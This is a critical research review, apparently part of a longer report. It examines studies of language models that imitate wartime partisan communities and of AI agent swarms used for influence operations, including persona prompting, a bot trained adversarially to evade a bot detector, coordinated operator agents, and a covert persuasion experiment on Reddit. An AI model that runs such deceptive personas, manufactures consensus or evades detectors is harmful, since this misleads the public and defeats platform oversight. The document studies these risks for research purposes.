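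Research on other ways of making models forget gives reason for caution. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes tests of eight methods on 398 saved model versions, in which models that appeared to have forgotten information still held it in accessible form. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough to inspect directly. Neither paper examined the attention-head method as Gerard, Chang and Volkova applied it to Bucha.

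The models did not act uncertain, although Gerard, Chang and Volkova describe the result as genuine uncertainty. Asked about Bucha in 2022, one described a town in Lower Austria with a castle from the 8th century. Su and colleagues had seen the same effect. After they reversed the heads associated with San Francisco, a model listed New York City and London among the cities of California. After a similar change for dogs, a model named the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. These models gave false answers confidently, unlike a reader who sees the first report of an explosion and knows that the facts aren't in yet.

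Gerard, Chang and Volkova argue that the method leaves general abilities intact, citing benchmark results from Su and colleagues that include a change of −0.08 per cent on a common-sense test for one model. Those results come from an experiment that *strengthened* heads associated with reasoning, so they are not evidence about switching heads off. The 98.0 per cent figure for unrelated facts is better support, although it covers only factual recall.

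### The scores

After blocking the facts about the event, the researchers gave the models descriptions that left out its name and sorted the answers into frames. The table shows how far the models' answers diverged from the real community's, so a lower number means a closer match. The last two rows show results from repeating the experiment with American partisans on Twitter and the presidential debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on 10 September 2024.

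| Community and event | Fine-tuned | Persona prompt | Tuned to the other side | Untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bloggers, Bucha | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Ukrainian bloggers, Bucha | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Russian bloggers, Mariupol | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Ukrainian bloggers, Mariupol | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| US conservatives, debate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
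| US liberals, debate | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The oracle scored between 0.05 and 0.09. In every row, a model aligned with the right community came much closer than one aligned with the wrong community. This is the study's best evidence that something specific to each side carried over.

Models tuned to the opposing side also did better than the untuned model, again in every row. For the Russian bloggers on Bucha, the model tuned to the opposing side scored 0.29 and the untuned model 0.46, where lower is better. On this scale, about half of the gain from fine-tuning came from something the two sides share, perhaps just writing like a wartime partisan rather than a neutral assistant.

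The persona prompt did nearly as well as fine-tuning, and slightly better for American liberals. The largest gap in the table is 0.04, while scores typically varied by about 0.03 from run to run. Fine-tuning may have a small advantage, but these data are weak evidence for it. In other experiments, tuning a model on a community's posts has sometimes failed to make it take the expected side.

Gerard, Chang and Volkova also report that all comparisons between the real communities and the aligned models were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). Such tests are normally used to detect a difference between two distributions. Taken at face value, the result means that the models' answers differed detectably from the bloggers', so it does not confirm that they matched.

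### How much a score of 0.15 can hide

The invented models below make the scale easier to judge. Each row gives the share of a model's answers that call Bucha staged, that rely on official denial, and that do neither. The corresponding shares for the Russian bloggers are 66.5, 28.55 and 4.95 per cent.

| Model's answers (staged / official denial / other) | Divergence | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
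| 75 / 20 / 5 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Any regular reader of a Russian channel would recognise the mix in the top row. The model in the bottom row misses the community's frames in two out of five answers, which is eight times the bloggers' rate, yet its divergence is only 0.14. If the persona prompt's 0.15 is also a divergence, its answers could match the community's just as poorly.

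The square root matters because some software returns it by default. The Jensen-Shannon function in SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, returns the "distance", which is the square root of the divergence. If the published scores are distances, 0.15 corresponds roughly to the middle row, and the match is much better than it looks.

The paper labels its scores as divergence, but two of its other figures suggest that they are square roots of divergences. While choosing the persona prompt, the researchers compared its output with the human-labelled posts using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and all the values were under 0.15. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most half of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it should have been below 0.075, or below about 0.11 if they used logarithms with different bases for the two. But the scores for the same prompt on Bucha and Mariupol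 run from 0.12 to 0.16. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers may have run the earlier check on models with their facts intact.

The other clue is that their scores correlate at 0.999 with the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far two distributions differ. That distance is almost proportional to the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and tracks the divergence itself less closely, so the scores are probably square roots. The same version came closest either way, but a score of 0.15 is a good imitation if it is the square root and a mediocre one if it is the divergence itself.

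The Ukrainian-tuned model's score of 0.29 is strange, whether it is a divergence or the square root of one. Ukrainian bloggers said that the killings in Bucha were real, so if the model imitated them faithfully, almost all of its answers should fall into "other" when sorted into the Russian frames. A model with every answer in "other" would have a divergence of about 0.86. For a divergence of 0.29, at least 39 per cent of the model's answers must have fallen into the two Russian denial frames, or at least 70 per cent if 0.29 is a square root.

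That holds as long as the score compares overall shares in these three categories. Perhaps tuning on Ukrainian posts made the model deny the massacre surprisingly often. Or the classifier, which used a list of Russian frames, may have labeled too many responses as denial. That would also have inflated the scores of the Russian-tuned models.

### Giving the same answer twice

Gerard, Chang and Volkova also tested whether a model keeps to one frame or switches at random. They drew five answers to each prompt and computed the entropy of the frames. Five answers in the same frame give 0 bits, a 4-to-1 split gives 0.72, and a 3-to-2 split gives 0.97.

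For Ukrainian bloggers on Bucha, the fine-tuned model's answers had an average entropy of 0.65 bits and the persona prompt's 0.69, so with both, typically about four of the five answers used the same frame. The model tuned to the other side averaged 1.23 bits and the untuned model 1.57. The researchers also express these as fractions of 2.81 bits, the maximum for seven frames. But five answers can use at most five frames, so the highest possible entropy is 2.32 bits, and the untuned model was closer to random than the published fraction of 0.56 implies.

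Low entropy means that a model's answers are consistent, but they may still be wrong. The researchers also sampled the answers with little randomness, which makes them more alike, though this applied to every version equally.

The entropy figures suggest that the wording of the prompt determined much of the fine-tuned model's choice of frame. Taken together, the Ukrainian bloggers' posts on Bucha have an entropy of about 1.9 bits, because the community uses several frames frequently. The model roughly reproduced that mix overall but mostly stuck to one frame for any given prompt, so different prompts must have brought out different frames.

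### Six models with the same gaps

The main scores match those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Gerard, Chang and Volkova repeated the Bucha experiment on five other models. The six models come from three families and have 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the Russian bloggers, fine-tuned versions scored between 0.09 and 0.13 and persona prompts between 0.13 and 0.17. Larger models did slightly better. Entropy showed the same mild trend, falling from 0.72 bits for the smallest Llama model to 0.65 for the largest.

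For both communities, switching between any two of the six models changes the scores for all versions by exactly the same amount. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, scores 0.02 lower than the 3-billion one for fine-tuning, both forms of the persona prompt, the wrong side and no side. Measurements that vary by 0.02 to 0.06 from run to run would not normally line up like that. Until someone explains or reproduces the pattern, the six models shouldn't count as six separate confirmations.

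### Habit or memory

The central inference is that a model must have learned a general habit if it reacts to an event as the community did but can't recall the event. The main objection is that the model could instead have learned the community's reaction to that particular event.

Before the deletion, the models answered more than nine in ten questions about Bucha correctly, so their original training text must have covered the massacre. Coverage of Bucha commonly included Russia's claim that the scene was staged, and the training text may well have included pro-Russian posts too. Fine-tuning only on posts from before the event can't undo this exposure, because Meta and the other developers had already trained the base models on that text.

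Deletion doesn't remove it either. The researchers chose the heads by contrasting Bucha with other wartime events, so the method was designed to leave everything else about the war in place, including how pro-Russian writers usually respond to reports of atrocities. One blogger called Bucha another fake in the style of the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in Syria, so the accusation was already familiar before this war. The fine-tuned model could also have learned this response from the bloggers' posts about the Mariupol theatre, which came before Bucha and were eligible as training material.

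A prompt can also reveal what type of event it describes without naming it. A description of civilians found dead in a suburb that Russian troops had occupied already implies who stands accused. An example in the appendix even names Bucha, the accused army and the Western media as the source of the report. The fine-tuned model replied that the reports were a planned provocation and that much of the footage could be staged. Whether or not that example was part of the final test, a prompt like it supplies most of the information needed for a partisan reply, while the first reports of a real explosion may not.

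Gerard, Chang and Volkova's reply rests on their controls. The untuned model and the model tuned to the other side received the same prompts but responded differently, so the prompts can't explain everything. This answers the objection about hints well, but it answers the objection about memory much less well, because a persona prompt or a round of tuning could work by steering a model towards reactions it had already absorbed.

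The near-tie between the persona prompt and fine-tuning fits that explanation well. The prompt is a single sentence and contains no information about how Russian bloggers treat evidence. If it is enough to produce a mix of answers close to theirs, the model must already have had most of the information it needed. Fine-tuning would then mainly select a stance the model had already learned.

Of the three events, the American debate is the one most clearly absent from the models' training text. Meta gives December 2023 as the cut-off for these Llama models, nine months before Harris and Trump met, so the text could not have included reactions to the debate. Of the conservative posts, 47 per cent said that the debate was rigged or the moderators biased, while 68 per cent of the liberal posts contrasted Harris's composure with Trump's behaviour. Aligned models again came close to the mix of reactions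 in each group.

That supports transfer to an unseen event, but the debate was unusually predictable. Conservatives had complained about biased moderators for years, and the Twitter collection starts in May 2024, so the posts available for tuning include the period of Trump's June debate with Joe Biden. The comparison also rests on only 272 conservative and 386 liberal posts. It shows that models can transfer a community's reaction to another event of a familiar kind. A missile strike of unknown origin, on which the community itself hasn't settled on a position, would be a harder test.

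### The right mix on the wrong posts

All of these scores compare totals, so a model could produce the right proportion of each frame and still attach the frames to the wrong reports. Wen and colleagues found something similar with their Reddit benchmark, in which two of Google's Gemini models wrote comments on news about COVID-19.

About 22 per cent of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sarcastic 37 per cent of the time when it had no information on the community. When it was given the community's name and self-description and told to reason step by step, the rate fell to 22 per cent, almost exactly that of the real comments. But it matched the tone of the actual comments on a given article less often, 31 per cent of the time instead of 36.

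Giving the same model the community's name improved the match in tone for 79 communities and worsened it for 85. On the simpler question of whether a comment was positive, negative or neutral, the model was right 63 per cent of the time without the name and 62 per cent with it.

Part of this is unavoidable, because members of a community disagree. Even copying the tone of the most upvoted real comment would have scored only 68 per cent. Wen and colleagues also used prompts alone, so a tuned model might do better. Their forums were also far more varied than two camps in a war. But an operator who wants to influence the discussion of one explosion needs the right reaction to that explosion, which a good average over many prompts doesn't guarantee.

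### Figures that do not agree

Several numbers in the paper conflict with each other or with earlier papers on the same data:

- The Telegram collection supposedly starts in October 2022, five months after the last post analysed. In their study of othering, Gerard and colleagues date it from October 2015. The slip also appears in Gerard, Volkova and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Information Narrative Detection and Evolution on Telegram during the Russia-Ukraine War*, so it was probably copied from there.
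- That earlier paper counts about 2 million posts in the same three months, against roughly 100,000 in the experiment. The smaller figure may be a sample.
- The text mentions 568 channels, but the two sides add up to 502.
- The annotators labelled 1,247 Russian posts about Bucha from a set that contained 1,172.
- At the chosen strength of deletion, accuracy on Bucha is 0.0 per cent in one place and 1.3 per cent in another.

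None of these would change the order of the scores, but they make the work harder to reproduce, and it should be reproduced because of the unexplained regularities.

### What an operator would gain

Someone running an influence operation has less reason than a scientist to care whether a model has learned a general way of responding or is reusing responses to specific past events. If the next reported atrocity resembles earlier ones, a model trained on the old denials will produce usable new ones. The difference becomes important when an event is unlike those that came before.

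Gerard, Chang and Volkova present their method as a safety tool for finding biases that survive when a model lacks the facts, and a recognisable stance might also help investigators detect such models. They warn that the work is dual-use, meaning that it can also serve harmful purposes. Their results suggest that the harmful use needs little of the engineering. An operator using a persona prompt, the lowest level of use, would have scored within 0.04 of the fine-tuned model on both events in the war.

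## Other model tests: taking sides, and many agents acting together

Gerard, Chang and Volkova tuned models on the posts of one side's bloggers, and the models then reacted much as those bloggers had. Developers have also adapted models to Ukrainian or Russian for more ordinary reasons, such as better grammar. Tests from 2026 suggest that adapting a model to a side's language doesn't reliably give it that side's politics, so an operator couldn't count on getting a partisan model just by downloading one of these.

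### A Ukrainian model that leaned towards Russian claims

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and three models built on it. Lapa is a version for Ukrainian and Saiga is a version for Russian. MamayLM is also meant for Ukraine, but a Bulgarian institute developed it.

The questions covered ten disputes about the war. Subjects included Crimea, the "Nazi regime" that Russia says it is fighting, the claim that the United States organised the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 as a coup, and the denial of the killings in Bucha. Each question paired a position that Kamińska and Klynina consider factual and internationally recognised, for example that Ukrainians are a distinct nation, with the Russian state's version. The model had to divide 100 per cent between the two, which gives comparable numbers and prevents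 vague answers.

Kamińska and Klynina asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two formats. In the analytical format, the model had to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments on both sides before giving its percentages. In the conversational format, it first wrote roughly three sentences on each position. They ran every combination five times and got the same percentages each time, but the repeats add no evidence because they had turned off the randomness in the models' output.

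The table gives the averages for the analytical questions in Russian.

| Model | Adapted for | Average support for the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 | Neither side | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Lapa favoured the Russian version on six of the ten questions. It was also the weakest of the four in English and Ukrainian, at 9.5 and 12 points below the group's average, compared with 18.5 points below it in Russian.

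The widest gap was on the "Nazi regime" claim, where Lapa gave the factual position 30 per cent and Saiga gave it 95. Their answers contained mostly the same facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far-right parties, but Saiga called the opposing arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as legitimate history.

Lapa did better on atrocities. Its support for the factual position on Bucha was at least 60 per cent in every language and format. On Crimea, all four models scored exactly 75 per cent when asked in Russian in the analytical format. Kamińska and Klynina think that both subjects are so well documented that tuning makes little difference. That is plausible for Bucha, but on Crimea two of the models also produced identical text. Separately tuned models rarely do that, so it could indicate a testing error.

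Kamińska and Klynina call their overall result a "Fine-Tuning Paradox". MamayLM makes the result less paradoxical, since it was also built for Ukraine and scored near the top, within half a point of Saiga. Lapa, the other Ukrainian model, scored lowest, so the result may have more to do with Lapa than with Ukrainian tuning in general. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's tuning text was mostly literature and everyday language, while Saiga's included Russian-language journalism that rebuts these claims. This is a guess, since they did not inspect either set of texts.

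The percentages can also change with the answer format and conflict with the model's written answer. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians and Russians are one people, Gemma wrote in the analytical format that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, but then gave that position 35 per cent. In the conversational format, it gave the same position 75 per cent. MamayLM's Russian answers were 8.5 points above the group's average in one format and slightly below it in the other.

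### The language of the question

Asking a question in a different language can shift a model's answers without any tuning. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) put twenty statements about the war to three commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages. The statements came in pairs, such as one blaming NATO's expansion for the war and another blaming Russia's expansionism. Each model rated its agreement with every statement ten times in each language, for a total of 67,200 scores.

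Chupilkin subtracted the models' average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from their average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The score runs from −100, entirely pro-Ukrainian, to 100, entirely pro-Russian. The models favored Ukraine in every language, scoring −70.5 in Ukrainian and −45.0 in Russian. When Chupilkin matched languages to the countries where they are official, the average country scored −47.9. The Russian score was close to that average, so most of the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian came from how strongly the models sided with Ukraine in Ukrainian.

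The country scores also followed real political divisions. Among 41 donor countries, those whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to have given more aid relative to the size of their economies (the correlation between score and aid was −0.71). Across 35 countries, the correlation between score and favourable views of Russia was 0.57.

Part of this pattern may reflect the models' weak grasp of some languages rather than politics. The score closest to zero was −27.3, for Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A model that barely understands Sango might give lukewarm ratings to both statements in a pair, which would move the balance towards zero and make it look more pro-Russian. Chupilkin also used automatic translations with automatic checks, so the statements may not mean the same in every language. Poor comprehension wouldn't explain the scores in Russian,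 which all three models handle well.

Chupilkin suggests that each side's propaganda enters models' training text, but does not trace any of it. Even when prompted in Russian, the models sided clearly with Ukraine, so for an operator, writing the prompt in Russian is a poor substitute for a persona prompt.

### What a model has just read

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, changed the news they gave the models, rather than the tuning or the language of the question. They used 111 questions about Ukraine from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Of these, 65 were about territory, such as whether one side would control a certain town by a certain date. Four models forecast how the prices would move, first with little more than the current price and then with English-language news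 and other material.

With minimal information, the three models that had not already been exposed to the outcomes overestimated Russia's chances of capturing territory by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with the later market price. With the English material, the average overestimate rose to 3.4 points. When Khandoga and colleagues added Ukrainian military sources, including posts from 16 Telegram channels, it fell only to 3.2 points.

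They also report that when the English material made a model raise its estimate of a Russian capture, the change was wrong 64 to 72 per cent of the time. This figure makes the effect look worse than it is, because only 3 of the 65 territorial questions ended in a yes. Most of the prices therefore had to fall eventually, and a model that raised its estimate for any reason would usually have been wrong. The shift from 2.0 to 3.4 points is better evidence because it compares the same models on the same questions with and without the news.

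The models' written reasoning was more lopsided than their forecasts. In 444 explanations, the phrase "advance into" appeared 77 times in connection with Russia and never with Ukraine. The explanations discussed what would happen "if Russia succeeds" 60 times, but never discussed Ukrainian success. This was partly because the questions mostly asked whether Russian forces would take a place. Also, 37 of the 60 cases came from the fourth model, whose training text already included the outcomes. That model made the most accurate forecasts and still wrote the most about Russian success, so a model's choice of words is a poor guide to which side it predicts will win.

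### A language is not a faction

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that tuned models copy a community's stance, because the experiments differ in what the models learned from and what they had to do.

Gerard, Chang and Volkova chose channels by allegiance, so their Russian-tuned model learned from people who supported the invasion. A developer who wants a model to be good at Russian has no reason to choose texts that way. Exiled journalists, opposition politicians and many Ukrainians also use Russian, and a model tuned on text from all these groups learns from people who disagree about the war.

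There is separate evidence that training on one-sided text does shift a model's stance. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes research in which additional training on Chinese state-coordinated media made open-weight models more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. It also warns that text needs more than correct grammar to persuade people in a particular political and cultural setting.

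The tasks also differed. The blogger-tuned models commented freely on an event, while Kamińska and Klynina asked for a percentage. In the analytical format, they first told the model to be a neutral historian, which meant dropping any partisan voice it had learned. Gemma's text and number contradicted each other in its answer about the "one people" claim, which also suggests that the two kinds of output don't measure the same thing.

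Nobody has yet given both tests to the same models. If the blogger-tuned models' free comments favored their bloggers' side but their percentages were neutral, the form of the question would explain much of the difference. If both favored the bloggers' side, the choice of training text would matter more. Until someone runs that comparison, Lapa and Saiga are good evidence that a model's national label does not predict its politics, but weak evidence about models tuned on a faction's posts.

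### The argument about swarms

Even a model with the right politics would be only one voice. In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues worry about many agents working together. An agent is a language model connected to a memory and to tools or accounts, so it can act as well as write.

Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about what they call "synthetic consensus". A swarm would plant a story in many unrelated online groups, then amplify it with its own accounts until the agreement looked spontaneous. Readers reasonably find a claim more credible when several people make it independently. In a passage quoted by Newton in *Malicious AI swarms could hijack democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues write that this independence collapses once one operator can speak "through thousands of masks".

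The argument assumes that the accounts look independent to readers and the platform, and that readers respond to the apparent agreement. The article tests neither assumption. Co-author David Garcia calls for research on how AI agents behave in large groups, according to idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026).

Without a definition of "swarm", any batch of machine-written posts might count as one. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which has the same lead author as the *Science* article, requires five properties, each a matter of degree. There must be several agents, and they must coordinate towards a shared aim. They must keep identities, memories or roles over time, and adapt to events, such as users' replies. They must also divide up the work and revise their tactics with less human direction than a conventional operation needs.

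The paper then separates four kinds of operation:

1. **AI-assisted content production.** People use a model to write, translate or vary messages.
2. **Coordinated synthetic personas.** Several accounts have distinct identities, but people largely direct them.
3. **Adaptive multi-agent campaigns.** Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. **Goal-revising swarms.** Agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals. The paper treats this as speculative.

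By this definition, fifty accounts that one person runs with a chatbot are not a swarm, however much they post. The paper reports no clear evidence, as of October 2026, that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

This ladder measures how much the agents do without people, while the five levels of use describe how the operator built or trained the model. A swarm therefore does not have to involve community tuning.

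### Staying in character

Each account in a swarm would have to maintain a consistent identity. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models small enough to run on a good personal computer can do this. Four models each played eight political characters, from far left to far right, with different tones and styles. They replied to 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each discussion, every character replied once to the original post and once to the most successful human counterargument, producing 11,520 replies in all.

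One of the four models then graded all the replies, with no human graders. The typical score was a little above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well a reply fitted the character's style, tone and politics. The choice of character affected the scores much more than the choice of model. The models never refused, so an operator would not have needed to remove any refusals for this task.

The characters became more extreme when they argued. Depending on the model, the grader marked 42 to 64 per cent of the far-left and far-right characters' replies to the original post as extreme, and 69 to 85 per cent of their replies to a counterargument. An operator who wants to provoke people might welcome this, but one who wants an account to pass as a reasonable member of a group would not.

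The grading is the weak point, because a language model judging whether a reply sounds like a sarcastic right-winger may rely on the same stereotype as the model that wrote it. Real sarcastic right-wingers may write differently. The characters were also broad political types, whereas a member of a particular Telegram channel has to know its jokes and history.

Olejnik suggests that such consistency could make the machines detectable, because people vary more. Testing this would require grading human commenters in the same way and comparing how much they vary.

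### A bot trained against a detector

Olejnik's study used prompts to create its characters. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead tuned their bot, EvoBot, on posts by human users from 12 Twitter communities. They then trained it for four more rounds against a detector built to tell bots from people. EvoBot learned to favour posts that the detector classified as human, and the detector learned from EvoBot's latest posts.

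EvoBot is a level 4 system because it was trained on real users' posts. It comes close to level 5, but its feedback came from a detector rather than an audience.

EvoBot became harder to detect with each round, but its final version was only slightly harder to detect than the ordinary bots already in the data. A detector that had never seen EvoBot had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.39 against the final version and 0.42 against the ordinary bots.

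Kong and colleagues also tested whether a group of EvoBots would react to the war as real users had. They picked one major event for each day from 24 February to 13 March 2022, had the model post on behalf of real accounts, and used a separate program to rate the sentiment of every post from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The table compares the results with the real posts from those days. The daily error is the average gap between the simulated and the real group's sentiment on the same day.

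| Source of the posts | Average sentiment | Spread among users | Daily error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | −0.239 | 0.670 | |
| EvoBot | −0.237 | 0.480 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | −0.256 | 0.435 | 0.135 |
| Llama 2, prompted | −0.324 | 0.405 | 0.202 |
| Bounded-confidence formula | −0.304 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

EvoBot's overall average almost matches the real one, but its errors on individual days partly cancelled out. On a typical day it was off by 0.101, which is more than two fifths of the real average. The last row shows a formula from 2000 in which simulated people move towards opinions that are not too far from their own. The formula involves no language, yet its daily error was almost the same as EvoBot's. EvoBot's main advantage was that its simulated users disagreed with one another much more than the formula's did, though still less than real people do.

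Sentiment scores also don't measure whom a post blames. Furious posts about Russia and about NATO can get the same score, so a simulated crowd could match the real one in mood while taking the opposite side. Meta also released Llama 2, the model EvoBot is based on, more than a year after these events, so it may already have learned people's reactions to them in training. The same problem affects the stance-transfer results on Bucha and Mariupol.

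### Agents that find one another

Neither of these studies gave the agents a common plan. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulated social network with 50 agents. Ten were operators assigned to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election, and half of these 40 were sympathetic to the campaign. All 50 agents ran on the same language model, which the researchers prompted but did not tune.

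Orlando and colleagues varied what the operators knew. In the first version, the operators shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In the second, they knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results at regular intervals and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. The researchers ran each version three times.

| Measure | Common goal only | Known teammates | Shared planning |
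|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of operators' posts, where 1 is identical | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

The operators' re-sharing changed almost as much when they knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. Orlando and colleagues conclude that a campaign may not need a central command, since agents that know who their allies are will support one another without one.

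A discrepancy in the paper weakens this conclusion. The main text says that the operators received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to the appendix, the prompt for the second version added explicit instructions for coordination along with the teammates' names. If the appendix is right, the agents coordinated partly because they were told to.

Even before the operators knew who their teammates were, 82 per cent of their re-shares went to fellow operators. If they had spread their re-shares evenly over the other 49 accounts, the figure would have been only 18 per cent. The hashtag is a likely reason, because at first only operators used it, so it showed who they were.

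The operators' posts were also very similar to one another, while ordinary users' posts had a similarity of only about 0.62. The agents behaved more like the crude networks that investigators already know than like the swarms Schroeder and colleagues fear, whose members seem unconnected. A more careful operator could give each agent a different voice, perhaps by tuning each one on a different community, but Orlando and colleagues did not try this.

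Better coordination brought the operators more re-shares from ordinary users, but their audience did not become more diverse, and comments per post stayed at about 0.33. Orlando and colleagues point out that using the hashtag did not necessarily mean agreeing with the campaign.

### Ten thousand simulated civilians

The largest of these simulations is in *IO Factory* (2026). Olejnik, Dong and colleagues simulated a whole campaign, from studying the audience to adjusting the message, and also tried to measure changes of opinion. Schroeder is again a co-author, as are two others from the *Science* article, so the simulation does not come from an independent group.

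Olejnik and colleagues simulated 10,000 civilians on a social network in each run. They paired the runs so that the two in a pair matched, except that one also had 1,000 operators and a manager that gave the operators private guidance. They then compared how far the civilians' opinions moved in the two runs. In one campaign the operators tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and in another they tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Each campaign had 13 pairs of runs.

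Compared with the paired runs, the operators raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132 points, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points, all on a scale from 0 to 10. All three differences were statistically significant.

The civilians did not decide for themselves how far to change their minds. When a civilian saw a relevant post, a language model rated it, and a formula calculated the shift:

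Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*.

Here *p* is how persuasive the rating model found the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in the source, and *u* is how easily that civilian changes. The factor *r* shrinks when the civilian has seen the same post before. The factor *d* is the post's direction, *γ* is the rating model's confidence, and *λ* is a general rate of change that the researchers set before the run.

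The size of the final effect depends heavily on *λ*, a number that the researchers chose. Suppose that a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, its source has a trust value of 0.5, the rating model's confidence is 0.8, and *u*, *r* and *d* are all 1. The post moves the civilian by 0.02 points if *λ* is 0.1, and by 0.04 points if *λ* is 0.2.

The direction of the effect was also close to certain from the start. If none of the weights is negative, a post can only move a civilian in the direction it argues for, or not at all. A pro-Russian post can't irritate a reader into trusting Russia less. Adding 1,000 accounts that push one way will then almost always move the average that way. The significance tests show that the simulated effect was not an accident of a few runs, but they don't show that such a campaign would work on people.

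Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They present the system as a way to trace how a campaign unfolds under stated assumptions, and it is well suited to that. A researcher can change how the platform recommends posts, keep everything else the same, and follow which civilians saw what.

The same limit applies to the network built by Orlando and colleagues, where the ordinary users were language models too. In each simulation, a single model wrote the operators' posts and also either produced the audience's behaviour or rated the posts' persuasiveness. A post may appeal to a simulated reader because both come from the same model. Real audiences also have other things to do and know people offline who may disagree with what they read.

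The share of operators was also unrealistically high for a large platform such as X. They made up one in five accounts in the smaller simulation and one in eleven in the larger one. A campaign in a local Telegram group might reach such a share.

Only Kong and colleagues compared a simulated crowd with real people's posts about the war, and the simulated crowd was less varied. This matters especially for synthetic consensus, because if simulated readers agree with one another too easily, a simulation will tend to exaggerate how quickly a manufactured majority persuades everyone else.

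## Experiments on people: passing as a member and changing minds

Experiments on real people are better evidence than simulations, in which the designers decide how easily readers change their minds. One research team has tested a community-tuned model on a live forum without the members' knowledge.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose discussions Olejnik later used to test political characters. The person who starts a discussion there awards a mark called a delta to any comment that at least partly changes their mind.

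*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' short write-up, reports that they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In every condition, the model wrote 16 drafts and another language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content before an account posted it. The table shows how often comments earned a delta.

| Condition | What the model had to work with | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
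|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from past posts | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, and fine-tuning on forum comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That rate, just under 8 per cent, is lower than any of the three AI rates in the table. The researchers calculated their rates while the experiment was still running and left out posts that had since been deleted, which cut their sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the table overstates how well the AI accounts did.

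The human rate is also easy to beat, because it includes every casual reply, while each AI comment was the best of 16 candidates. When the researchers compared the AI accounts with experienced members, who had earned at least 30 deltas, the tuned model had a higher rate than about three quarters of them.

### Why the tuned model may have done worst

Models given only the post did almost twice as well as one tuned on the forum's most successful comments, even though tuning takes more resources.

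However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. All the tuned comments came from GPT-4o, while the other two conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Drafts from three models probably vary more than drafts from one, so the tournament may have included better comments in those conditions. Chance could also explain some of the gap between the generic and tuned conditions. If the 478 posts were split evenly, a gap that large would appear about one time in 25 even if the two were equally persuasive.

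A fair test would compare GPT-4o with and without tuning, using the same selection step. Outsiders can't make that comparison from the comments the forum's moderators released, because they aren't labelled by model or condition (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*).

Tuning could also have made the model less persuasive, because it taught the model to write more like people, and people on this forum rarely change anyone's mind. The researchers tried to avoid this by choosing only comments that had earned deltas, but a delta depends on the poster's openness as well as the comment's quality.

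The experiment also left out fresh events, where community tuning should matter most. The researchers skipped any post that required knowledge from after December 2023, the earliest training cut-off among their models, so they tested long-running arguments instead. The Decoder reports that one account blamed the West for the war in Ukraine, but that argument was years old by then.

### Invented lives

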